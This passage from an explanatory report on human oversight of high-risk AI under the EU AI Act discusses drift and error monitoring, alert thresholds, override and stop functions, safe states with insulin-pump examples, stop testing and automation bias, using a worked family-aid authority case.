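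Input checks work immediately because they do not depend on knowing the right decision, but they miss plausible errors. For example, they would not catch a form that lists a family's income as €2,900 instead of €1,900, because both figures look normal.

#### Calibrated uncertainty

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each output. The score is calibrated if it matches the system's actual accuracy, so that about 90% of decisions scored at 90% are correct. Analysts can check this by grouping past decisions by score and counting how many were right. If only 800 of 1,000 decisions scored at 90% were right, the system is overconfident, and a rule that refers decisions scored below 85% to an official would miss all 200 errors.

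Calibration alone does not make a score informative. If 2% of all decisions are wrong, software that reports 98% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help officials find the errors. The scores also need to be lower for decisions that are more likely to be wrong. A provider can test both properties before the sale, but the results may no longer hold once the applicants or the rules change.

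#### Drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or in its performance compared with when the provider tested it. One common measure of changing inputs is the population stability index (PSI). Analysts divide a characteristic into groups and compare each group's share of the current applications with its share of the test data:

PSI = Σ (current share − test share) × ln(current share ÷ test share)

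Σ is the sum over all the groups, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a large factory closes in the authority's region and the share of unemployed applicants doubles.

| Applicants | Share in test data | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 60% | 45% | −0.15 × ln(0.75) = 0.043 |
| Self-employed | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Unemployed | 15% | 30% | 0.15 × ln(2) = 0.104 |
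| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.147 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 indicates little change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 indicates moderate change, and a higher value indicates large change. A result of about 0.15 would therefore justify checking how well the software handles unemployed applicants.

These limits are conventions, and chance can produce high values in small samples. If an office divides 100 applications into ten groups and compares them with a large set of test data, random variation alone gives a PSI of about 0.09 on average. The formula also fails if a group is empty, so analysts usually merge very small groups.

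A more serious limitation is that the PSI measures a change in the applicants, which may or may not affect accuracy. The software might assess the extra unemployed applicants correctly. Conversely, if parliament raises the income limit for aid but nobody updates the software, the applicants may look the same as before and the PSI may stay near zero, while the software refuses families who now qualify. The authority can detect this only by comparing the software's decisions with the correct decisions under the new law.

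#### Error rates by group

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for some people. Suppose the software makes wrong decisions on 200 of 10,000 applications, an overall error rate of 2%. If 135 of those errors affect the 9,000 families who submit domestic documents and 65 affect the 1,000 who submit foreign documents, the error rate is 1.5% for the first group and 6.5% for the second.

The authority should also count wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately. Two groups could have the same error rate even though the software mostly refuses eligible families in one and mostly pays ineligible families in the other.

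Small groups are difficult to monitor. With an error rate of 2%, a group of 50 applicants a week would have one wrong decision a week on average, so three in one week might be due to chance. Analysts can combine several weeks of data, but families continue to be affected by errors in the meantime. The authority may also lack the data to identify some groups, or have good privacy reasons not to collect it.

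#### Late outcomes

Measuring calibration and error rates requires knowing which decisions were correct, which often takes a long time. An appeal may take months, and an audit may find a wrongful grant only after a year. Some errors are never found, because a wrongly refused family that does not appeal looks the same in the records as an ineligible one.

Appeals also give a distorted picture of the errors. Families who understand the rules or have a lawyer are more likely to appeal, so the groups with the most uncorrected errors may have the lowest appeal rates. The authority can reduce this by asking officials to decide a random sample of applications again, including ones that led to no alert or complaint.

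Sometimes the decision itself changes the outcome. AESIA recommends that the officials responsible for aid see how accurately the system predicts the social exclusion that finally occurs. But if the aid works, a family that the system correctly identified as at risk may never become excluded, and a simple comparison of predictions with outcomes would count that prediction as an error. The authority would learn more from checking whether the family met the criteria when it applied.

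Until outcomes are known, officials must rely on earlier signs, such as input checks, drift and a sudden change in the rate of refusals. The log should let them add each outcome to its original entry later, so that the provider can see which of these signs were useful.

### Setting the alert threshold

The authority's software decides 10,000 applications a week and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. It combines its warning signs into a risk score for each decision and flags every decision whose score is above a chosen threshold. At the current threshold, it flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones.

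| Decision | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The rule catches 90% of the errors, but only 27% of its flags are real errors, because correct decisions are so much more common that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the errors it catches. An official who finds nothing wrong in three flags out of four might conclude that the rule works badly, but 670 flagged decisions would contain about 180 errors, compared with only about 13 in a random selection of the same size.

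At ten minutes per case, reviewing the flags would take about 112 hours a week, or just over three full-time officials working 35 hours each. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions would take about 1,667 hours, or 48 officials.

The authority can change the threshold. Raising it produces fewer flags but more missed errors. The middle row shows the current setting.

| Threshold | Wrong decisions flagged | Correct decisions flagged | Total flags | Errors missed | Review time per week |
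|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% (140) | 1% (98) | 238 | 60 | 40 hours |
| Medium | 90% (180) | 5% (490) | 670 | 20 | 112 hours |
| Low | 97% (194) | 15% (1,470) | 1,664 | 6 | 277 hours |

As the threshold is lowered, each additional error takes longer to find. Moving from the high to the medium threshold catches 40 more errors and takes 72 more hours of work, or just under two hours per error. Moving from medium to low catches only 14 more and takes another 166 hours, or nearly 12 hours per error.

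Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm a missed error would cause. Spending 12 hours of an official's time may be justified if the error means that a family cannot pay its rent, but probably not if it means a €20 overpayment that the authority can recover later. The authority could therefore use a low threshold for refusals and a higher one for small grants. It should record who chose each threshold and why, since this choice affects more families than any single override.

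#### When staff cannot keep up

The calculation assumes that officials have time to review every flag. If the authority provides only 80 hours of review a week, enough for 480 cases, and keeps the medium threshold, officials will not reach 190 of that week's flags. About 51 of those would be real errors if officials took the cases in random order. If the software waits for a review before it sends a decision, 190 more families join the queue each week. If it sends the decisions anyway, the number of errors that pass without review rises from 20 to about 71.

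The authority would do better to review the cases with the highest risk scores first, or to raise the threshold openly and accept the consequences. If the threshold is low and there aren't enough staff to review every case above it, whoever opens the queue chooses which cases get reviewed, even though the threshold looks cautious in the technical documentation.

These figures also assume that officials recognise every error they review. They may not, so review can correct at most the 180 flagged errors.

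#### When the error rate changes

The number of flags is a poor measure of how well the software is working. If the software's error rate doubles to 4% and the flagging rule performs as before, it flags 360 wrong decisions and 480 correct ones. The total rises by only a quarter, from 670 to 840, while the number of missed errors doubles from 20 to 40. The share of flags that turn out to be real errors shows the change more clearly, rising from 27% to 43%. The authority can calculate that share only if it logs the result of each review.

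It must also look for errors among unflagged decisions, because the share of wrong decisions that the rule catches may fall too. If officials check 300 randomly chosen unflagged decisions and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged decisions are wrong. But 1% of 9,330 is 93 errors, well above the expected 20. A single week's sample can reveal a serious failure of the flagging rule, but the authority needs many more checks to confirm that the rule still works as intended.

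### Three layers of monitoring

No single overseer can use all this information. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight often needs at least three layers: real-time, systemic and compliance. In the authority's case, the layers could work as follows:

| Layer | Who monitors | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Officials | Each flagged application and the reason for the flag | Change the decision before it takes effect |
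| Systemic | The authority's analysts and the provider's developers | Drift, calibration and error rates by group | Adjust the threshold, or retrain or redesign the software |
| Compliance | A compliance officer | Complaints, overdue reviews and gaps in the logs | Require the authority or provider to correct a breach |

An official who reviews one application at a time is unlikely to discover that families with foreign documents face an error rate of 6.5%, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of cases. An analyst can see the pattern but may not know that the software misreads one country's birth certificates. The official who has just read three of those certificates knows this and needs a quick way to report it to the analyst.

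The layers describe roles, so one person can have several. In a small authority, the same official might correct a refusal and study the month's error rates. She should have separate time for each, because waiting families will seem more urgent than studying error rates.

The compliance layer is less clearly defined than the others. Gaube and colleagues describe it as real-time monitoring that enforces legal and contractual duties, but in their example a hospital's compliance officer requires retraining on the basis of patient reports, which take time to accumulate. Compliance monitoring is better defined by its purpose than by its speed.

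The systemic layer usually spans both provider and deployer. The authority knows which decisions its officials overturned and which families appealed, while the provider knows how the model works and whether other customers have the same problem. Articles 26 and 72 give both monitoring duties, but unless they agree on a format for sharing logs, each will have only part of the evidence. An official should also know which layer can suspend the software, because a problem that affects every application needs action before the monthly analysis.

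According to AESIA's guide, the aid system should show officials, in ordinary language, whether it follows the aid policies, how accurate it is and whether it treats similar families alike. It should also give them details of every prediction and decision. Technicians need the same information in technical terms. Families should be told the reasons for the amount of aid or the refusal, and the circumstances in which the system would have accepted their application.

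This gives officials both individual and aggregate information, and the provider would still have to decide which of it belongs on the screen where they review cases. The explanation to families can also help detect errors, a benefit AESIA does not mention. A family with three children that reads "refused because you have one child" will see the mistake at once and can report it long before an analyst would find it. For this to help with monitoring, the authority must treat such reports as monitoring data as well as individual complaints.

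### What overseers want from an interface

A system can calculate all the right measures and still present them in a way that leads people to work badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on co-design workshops, in which prospective users help to design a product. The twelve participants, in four groups of three, were computer science students and psychology researchers with experience of marking student work.

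The participants first had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises, with 41 answers each. This left less than 15 seconds per answer. They received the answers, the AI's marks and a sample solution on paper. They then discussed the experience and, in another session, drew the interface they would have liked.

Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later judged this inefficient, and some participants said it made them feel frustrated, bored or useless. One participant admitted falling back into old marking habits because of how the answers were laid out. Participants had no clear idea of what they should do now that the software did the marking.

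With hindsight, the participants preferred to focus on selected answers. Some wanted to examine extreme cases, such as answers with no points or full points, where they expected the AI to do worse. Others wanted to check the answers of students who had narrowly failed. All the groups added ways to sort or group the answers, and three included a score for the AI's confidence. One participant would "start with the things that AI has the lowest confidence in".

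Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each answer and provided only one for finishing the whole task. They feared that deciding on each answer separately would draw them back into marking. Another idea was to separate finding errors from correcting them, so that the overseer would not stop to re-mark each answer. Some groups also added reminders to take breaks or to finish after a certain time.

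The preference for fewer buttons conflicts with AESIA's general advice that a person should approve each output of a high-risk system. Fewer buttons suit a process where software decides most cases and people look for errors. Where an official must make every decision, the interface needs a way to record each one. Removing an approval button also removes a log entry, so the software would have to record which cases the overseer opened. Otherwise an auditor could not tell which answers the overseer had checked and which she had skipped.

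If the confidence scores are badly calibrated, sorting by confidence will put the most dangerous errors, wrong decisions with high confidence scores, at the bottom of the list. The aid software could reduce this risk by mixing some random cases into the queue.

Some participants also wanted company, so one group gave the AI a chatbot with a human-like name, and another added a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. Faas and colleagues caution that human-like features can encourage bias, over-reliance or emotional attachment. The authority could meet the same need more safely by letting officials discuss unusual applications with each other.

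The workshops are better evidence of how people approach an oversight task than of which interface works best. There were few participants, all aged 20 to 32, and they drew their designs on paper, so nobody measured whether these would help overseers find more errors. The sorting functions fit the threshold calculation, which shows how much work an authority saves by directing attention to risky cases. The case for removing the accept button is weaker until someone tests it with officials who do this work daily.

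Participants' feelings about the students may also affect which errors they look for. One felt bad about checking answers with full marks, because any correction would cost the student points. Another, who tried to save students from failing unfairly, had a more positive experience. An official might likewise prefer to look for wrongful refusals rather than wrongful grants. If the authority wants officials to find both, it should not let them choose all their own cases.

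## Override, stop and safe state

Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to decline to use the system in a particular situation, override an individual output, reverse an output that has taken effect, and halt the system. "Override" can mean either replacing an output or reversing it, but the software must handle the two differently.

### What each power requires

The table uses the software that decides applications for family aid.

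| Power | Example | What the system needs | What the authority needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to use | An official decides an unusual custody case alone | A way to complete a case without the software's output | Staff who can still decide cases themselves |
| Override | An official changes a proposed refusal to a grant | A hold between the output and its effect | Time to review the case during the hold |
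| Reverse | The authority withdraws last week's refusal and pays the family | The earlier state of the case, and a record of who received the output | Legal power and money to correct the decision |
| Halt | The authority suspends the software after a faulty update | A stop path that works even if the model does not respond, and a safe state to stop in | A manual process for new applications |

A design can accidentally remove officials' power to decide an application without the software, for example by preventing them from closing a case until the software has filled in a score.

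An official can override a refusal only while the software is holding it. Once the software has emailed the refusal, the official can only try to reverse it, which is harder because other people may already have acted on it. For example, restoring the old entry in the authority's database does not correct the copy that went to the housing office. The software also cannot undo some effects. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a manual for an AI coding tool, explains that no local control can reverse a sent message, so the tool requires approval beforehand.

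A system can be halted while work is still in progress. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) lists several ways to handle that work, including aborting at once, finishing the current step, and rolling back. If the aid software stops after recording a grant but before ordering the payment, the family has an approved grant but no money. Designers can avoid this by linking the two steps so that either both happen or neither does.

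The stop path should also be independent of the model. A stop button that only sends a request to the aid software will fail if the software has frozen, but a switch in the payment system that rejects all the software's instructions would still work.

The manual fallback may be the hardest part to provide. Without the software, the authority in the earlier example would need 48 officials to decide all 10,000 weekly applications. If it employs four, they can decide about 840 a week. If the authority pressed the stop button, more than 9,000 families would join the queue every week. AESIA mentions a business continuity plan for restoring the process that the system supports. The aid authority's plan would have to include extra staff and a rule on which families' applications to decide first.

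### Controllability under ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also called TS 8200, is an international technical specification that calls controllability a "technical prerequisite of human oversight". A system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

- it can represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it;
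- it can accept and execute the controller's instructions, which change its state.

Aid software fails the first condition if it displays "running normally" during a fault, and the second if it reports the fault but does not respond to the stop command.

A control point is any part of the interface where a controller can act, such as a software function or a physical switch. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The new controller has not yet changed anything, so an official who takes over a case must still decide it. The specification also counts the time, resources and side effects of an intervention as its cost, so a halt can have a high cost even if it works perfectly.

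An ISO/IEC specification recommends that designers define states that qualified people can observe, that defined operations can produce, and that last long enough to test. An uncertain state counts as unsafe. In an "out of control state", the system cannot receive or execute workable instructions, for example because communication has failed. That possibility is a reason to build the stop path separately, and the specification treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that provides the AI and one that provides the control.

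A provider that follows TS 8200 does not automatically meet Article 14. The specification allows the controller to be another machine, while the Act requires oversight by natural persons. TS 8200 is also not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. It defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to "unwanted consequences or loss of control", which would be difficult to satisfy literally in systems where every available state carries some risk.

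### Why a halt must end in a safe state

Cutting power to an insulin pump can endanger the patient. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose. Too much insulin can lower glucose until the person loses consciousness, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids called ketones. Pumps continuously deliver rapid-acting insulin, which soon wears off. According to the medical review *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls*, ketones can develop within four to six hours if delivery stops. Cutting the power could therefore protect a patient from an overdose but cause ketoacidosis later that day.

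The table describes a pump whose software adjusts the dose using a glucose sensor. It combines features of several products.

| State | What the pump delivers | How it enters this state | How it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | A dose recalculated every five minutes | The user turns on automation | Sensor data stop, glucose falls too low, or the user turns automation off |
| Limited | No more than a preprogrammed background rate | Sensor data are missing for 20 minutes | Valid sensor data return |
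| Suspended | Nothing | Glucose falls too low and the user ignores the alarm | Delivery resumes automatically within two hours |
| Manual | The background rate and any doses the user requests | The user turns off automation | The user turns it on again |
| Out of service | Nothing, so the user injects insulin with a pen | The pump fails | The user repairs or replaces it |

The description of the automated and limited states is based on the summary of the Omnipod 5 pump system reproduced by Innolitics. The US Food and Drug Administration's clearance documents for the pump's algorithm (FDA, 2025) describe the manual mode. The review *Severe Hypoglycemia* describes automatic suspension in other pumps. The British hospital guideline *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* recommends the pens as a fallback.

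In this design, halting the AI and stopping the pump are separate actions. If the user turns off the automation, the patient still receives background insulin. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* uses the term "fallback mode" for the state a device enters after detecting a fault. In one of its examples, a device loses its sensor, alerts the user and continues treatment at a preset level.

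*ARC-2* (2026), a proposed compliance framework, makes a similar distinction between withdrawing a system's authority and physically stopping it. It treats the decision to stop as a risk decision, like the decision to continue. It also cites the machinery standard IEC 60204-1, which has three categories of stop:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 slows the machine under control and then removes power.
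- Category 2 stops the machine under control and keeps the power on.

A robot lifting a patient out of bed might drop the patient in a Category 0 stop but could hold them in place in a Category 2 stop. If Article 14 asked only for a stop, it would be easier to satisfy literally, but a provider could then choose the stop that harms the patient.

The insulin pump has no state that is safe for every patient at all times. Background insulin is dangerous for someone whose glucose is already very low, but suspending it for hours is also dangerous. The provider therefore has to specify which state is safe under which conditions, and for how long.

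A stop procedure must also specify how to restart. *A Case of Multifactorial Diabetic Ketoacidosis Acquired in the Intensive Care Unit* describes how staff stopped a patient's insulin infusion after a slightly low glucose reading. About three hours later, his glucose had risen enough for the hospital's protocol to require a restart at half the previous rate. Nobody restarted the infusion or recorded the required hourly readings. The infusion remained off for 11 hours in total, and the patient developed ketoacidosis.

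The hospital's restart rule was sound, but it depended entirely on staff remembering it. A pump that resumes automatically has the same rule built into its design. In the US, FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires manufacturers of automated insulin controllers to show that safe therapy continues when communication fails and when it is restored.

### What the stop function does if a doctor approves every dose

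In AESIA's insulin example, no dose reaches the patient without a doctor's approval, so it may seem that there is nothing left to stop.

The stop function still has two uses. One is to interrupt an approved dose during delivery, for instance if the patient begins to feel faint. The other is to take faulty software out of service. AESIA gives the example of a device with a physical fault that measures blood values wrongly, which leads the software to propose an unsuitable dose. A doctor can reject that dose, but the software will propose another from the same bad data. Stopping the software removes the need to catch each error separately.

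The stop function does not help when the doctor fails to respond. If the pump delivers nothing until the doctor approves a dose, a long delay has the same effect as cutting the power. A safer design would continue the background rate and require approval only for changes to it.

The approval step also limits how often the software can adjust treatment. An algorithm that recalculates every five minutes produces 288 results a day, and a doctor who spent one minute on each would need almost five hours a day for a single patient. AESIA's arrangement could work for a few planned doses, but it would remove most of the benefit of an automated pump.

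### The timing condition

A person can prevent harm only if the whole response is fast enough:

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + system response time < time to harm

Both sides are measured from the moment the fault begins. The system response time is how long an action takes to have its effect. For an insulin pump, this includes the time the body takes to react to insulin or sugar.

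Safety standards already contain parts of this condition. The car safety standard ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition and points out that it assumes an attentive driver, so it cannot apply directly to highly automated cars. When a fallback mode requires a response from the user, FDA's guidance asks manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time and the time available to prevent a hazardous situation.

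The following examples are two faults in an insulin pump. The times are invented, except for the four hours in the first case, which is at the lower end of the range for ketone development.

| Step | Blocked tube at 2 p.m. | Excessive dose at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 60 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Understand | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Decide | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Act | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
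| Response to treatment | 25 minutes | 15 minutes |
| **Total** | **120 minutes** | **265 minutes** |
| **Time to harm** | **240 minutes** | **60 minutes** |

In the afternoon, the patient hears a high-glucose alarm, finds the blocked tube and injects insulin with a pen, with two hours to spare. At night, a faulty sensor reports that her glucose is high when it is normal, and the software orders a large dose. She sleeps until six o'clock, when the insulin is already in her body and a halt cannot remove it. A better stop button would not help her, because detection alone takes four times as long as the harm takes to occur.

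Only an automatic limit can protect a patient while she sleeps. An insulin pump could cap the amount it delivers over several hours, even if the software commands more. FDA says manufacturers should consider constraints such as limits on the total amount and the rate of change. The cap must still allow the larger doses that some patients need after meals, so it may reduce the harm without preventing it entirely.

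Automatic suspension would not work here because it relies on the same faulty sensor. When the sensor is accurate and glucose is falling, suspension can protect a sleeping patient. *Severe Hypoglycemia* reports that it reduces the time patients spend with low glucose, particularly at night. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) for a predictive version from Medtronic shows that the technology is still in use.

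An automatic limit must be in place before an emergency. *ARC-2* quotes ISO 13850, a standard on emergency stops, which provides that such a stop "shall not be applied as a substitute for safeguarding measures". Automated lane-keeping systems apply the same principle by stopping the car if the driver ignores a demand to take over.

A provider should not check the timing condition against average response times alone. If most patients deal with a blocked tube in two hours but one in ten takes five, the average looks safe even though the slower patients are at risk. The provider should check the condition against the slow responses it can reasonably expect, including those of people who are asleep or dealing with another alarm.

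### When the overseer is silent

If the overseer does nothing, an approval gate blocks the action, while a veto window lets it proceed after a set time.

At the medium alert threshold described earlier, the aid authority's officials don't have time to review 190 of the flagged decisions each week. About 51 of these are wrong and 139 are correct.

| Default | 139 correct decisions | 51 wrong decisions |
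|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Families wait until an official reviews the case | Errors have no effect until then |
| Three-day veto window | Families receive the decision after three days | Errors take effect after three days |

The gate delays 190 families to hold back 51 errors, or about 3.7 families per error. If officials eventually review every case and recognise the errors, the gate does less harm whenever a wrong decision is more than 3.7 times as harmful as the delay to one family. A refusal that leaves a family unable to pay its rent seems likely to be that harmful.

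Among the 9,330 unflagged decisions, only 20 are wrong. A gate on these decisions would delay about 467 families per error, so it would be justified only if an error did at least 467 times as much harm as a delay. The authority could reasonably put a gate on flagged decisions and let the rest go out automatically.

These ratios change as the queue grows. If the authority adds no staff, 1,900 families will be waiting after ten weeks. At 480 reviews a week, a family joining the end of the queue will then wait about four weeks, and delays from understaffed review can cause as much hardship as the errors that review prevents.

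The authority can reduce this harm by choosing the default separately for each kind of decision. If the software proposes ending a family's existing aid, a gate keeps the payments going until an official agrees, at the risk of overpayment. If the software proposes a new grant, a veto window lets the family receive the money unless an official objects. In both cases the family gets aid when nobody responds, and a mistaken payment is usually easier to correct than several months without aid.

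A veto window is useful only if it satisfies the timing condition. A three-day window that opens on Friday evening may close before anyone has seen the decision. A longer window gives officials more time but delays every correct decision.

Neither an approval gate nor a veto window works well for every insulin dose. A gate may leave the patient without insulin, and a veto window would have to close before the next calculation five minutes later. Automatic limits suit routine doses better, with approval reserved for unusual changes that can wait.

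### Who may use the stop function

ISO/IEC defines a human controller as an authorised person, so the provider and deployer have to decide whom to authorise. An official who notices a fault in the aid software on Saturday may have to wait until Monday if only a senior manager is allowed to stop it. But if anyone with a password can stop it, a mistake or a malicious employee could delay thousands of payments.

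*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, tends to favour wide access to the stop function. Where the safety risk is high, a provider that restricts the function to certain people must give a detailed, risk-based justification. The stop must take priority over all other functions, remain active until someone resets it, and require explicit confirmation before the reset. The guideline also warns that a sudden shutdown can be dangerous, so potential users need instruction.

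These requirements make it sensible to separate the right to stop from the right to restart. For example, any official on duty could suspend automatic decisions, but only a manager and a technician together could resume them. Two people would then have to make the same error to restart the system by mistake, though one person could still delay decisions by stopping it unnecessarily. This arrangement suits the aid software better than the pump, because an insulin patient cannot safely wait for two people to authorise a restart.

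A person with access to a stop control must also be able to use it quickly. *A heuristics matrix for evaluating the learnability of safety critical medical systems* describes an insulin pump on which the user must unlock the device, open the main menu, find "Suspend Delivery" near the bottom and confirm the choice. The pump blocks suspension if the blood glucose level has changed in the previous 12 minutes or a requested dose is still active. These conditions may have a clinical reason, but they conflict with the idea that a stop should take priority over every other function, and they could prevent a user from cutting short an excessive dose.

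### Testing override and stop functions

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act's requirements into checks for assessors, including whether an operator can take control at any time and whether the system can transfer control to a person when it fails. They class both checks as controls, a category for process-based assurance such as governance and documentation, rather than as tests of how the system behaves. An assessor who only read the manual for the stop function would not discover that the button no longer works.

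Buscemi and colleagues do count controlled fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause failures, as a test of resilience. Testers can use the same method on the stop function. For the aid software, the trials could include the following:

- **Stop in every state:** testers halt the software while it is idle, calculating, sending a letter and ordering a payment, and check what happens to each unfinished case.
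- **Stop during a fault:** they freeze the model or disconnect the network and check that the stop path still works.
- **Response time:** they measure how long the last decision takes to stop after someone presses the button, including at the busiest time of the week.
- **Reversal:** they reverse a batch of test decisions and check that the payment system and every other recipient have the corrected version.
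- **Fallback and restart:** officials work without the software for a day, then bring it back without losing or duplicating any cases.

One successful trial is weak evidence that a stop works reliably. If the stop works in all of 59 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time under the same conditions. A 5% failure rate would be far too high for a surgical robot or a pump, so the manufacturer would need many more trials as well as an analysis of possible faults.

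The tests should include users, because a fallback that depends on them fails if they cannot operate it. The FDA recommends verifying that users can respond and perform the expected tasks when a fallback mode requires their action. It also recommends that a device returning to automatic operation ask the user about any treatment given in the meantime. Testers should therefore check that the pump accounts for insulin injected with a pen before it calculates the next dose.

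ISO/IEC's specification has separate sections on functional testing, non-functional testing, and validation after the fact. For the aid software, a functional test would check that the stop works, and a non-functional test could measure how quickly it works. The authority should repeat both tests after a substantial update, since new code may have changed how the stop works.

### Halting a system after people have used its advice

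Critics of stop functions could object that stopping an advisory system achieves little. If a recruiter has already rejected 200 applicants after reading the system's ranking, stopping the software will not reverse those rejections. The software may also not be running when someone discovers the problem.

The objection is correct about past outputs, because a halt affects only what the system does next. Applicants who have already received wrong decisions need those decisions reversed. But most advisory systems keep producing advice, so a halt can still limit the damage. Suppose an update doubles the aid software's error rate from 2% to 4%, and the authority discovers this after three weeks, when the update has caused about 600 additional wrong decisions. Halting the software does not help those families, but it prevents about 200 more wrong decisions each week.

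Halting an advisory system should therefore include withdrawing advice that people have not yet used. A faulty ranking that recruiters still have open or saved in a spreadsheet can influence them long after the software has stopped. The provider could mark the ranking as withdrawn and notify everyone who has opened or exported it. This requires a record of who received each output and which model version produced it.

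Deleting a bad ranking is not enough to reverse a hiring decision based on it, because the recruiter may remember which candidates had low scores. A colleague who has not seen the ranking should reconsider the applications, preferably before anyone accepts the job. After the successful candidate starts work, the employer can apologise to the others or invite them to apply for another post, but it may be unable to restore their original chance.

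When a decision is hard to reverse, the employer needs to wait before acting on the software's advice. It could keep all rejections pending until the application period ends, so that an error found in the second week is caught before anyone is rejected. The stop function could then halt the pending rejections, even though the software only gives advice.

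## Automation bias and what design can do about it

Automation bias makes an overseer prone to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an official confirms a refusal that the aid software wrongly proposed. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when the official overlooks a misread birth certificate that has no alert beside it. Override and stop functions do not help in either case, because the official sees no reason to use them.

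Researchers knew about both errors long before the AI Act. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer that monitored the instruments and made recommendations. These participants missed events that the computer did not point out and followed wrong recommendations that reliable instruments contradicted. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, but affected the most experienced least.

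### A duty to enable awareness

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They argue that the duty should fall on the deployer instead of the provider, or at least on both. The bias arises at the deployer, where people use the system, and the provider controls only some of its causes.

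| Cause of automation bias | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|
| Interface design and the way it presents information | Provider |
| Instructions and warnings | Provider |
| Training, workload and accountability for results | Deployer |
| Working environment | Deployer |
| Tiredness and conscientiousness | The overseer, though the deployer sets the shifts and selects the staff |

Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat the duty as mere notification. The provider of the aid software could add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual and do nothing more. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also think the deployer shares the duty, since Article 26 requires it to give overseers the necessary competence, training and support. But Article 26 does not mention automation bias, and they present their interpretation of it as plausible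 but unsettled.

Awareness may also be too narrow an aim. An official who understands automation bias can still succumb to it when tired, and a lighter caseload could reduce the bias without making her more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament called for design, training and oversight to "overcome" the bias, a more demanding aim than awareness. They propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research, so that providers would have to keep up with what works.

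The duty is hard to enforce because a single wrongful refusal rarely proves automation bias. The official might have made the same mistake without the software. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine the working conditions and check the logs for approvals that came too quickly.

People also sometimes disagree about what the right result would have been. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider treats a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test, but the employer may still consider it fair. EU equality law has so far relied more on context than on a fixed percentage.

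A deployer that meets the duty to make officials aware of automation bias may still break data protection law. If the officials draw strongly on the software's proposals, the results could count as automated decisions under the GDPR, following the SCHUFA ruling.

The Act mentions only the risk of relying on a system too much. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers may have an incentive to design systems that encourage people to reject outputs too often. The deployer would then bear the consequences of the extra errors, and some applicants would be turned down even though the system had correctly decided in their favour.

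### What recent experiments found

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found more aversion than over-reliance when it tested oversight on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

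Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to receive advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it would prevent discrimination. The two groups were equally likely to follow the advice.

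Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Advice from the fair AI removed this preference, while advice from the generic AI led professionals to favour men and to discriminate against Italians. Yet the professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

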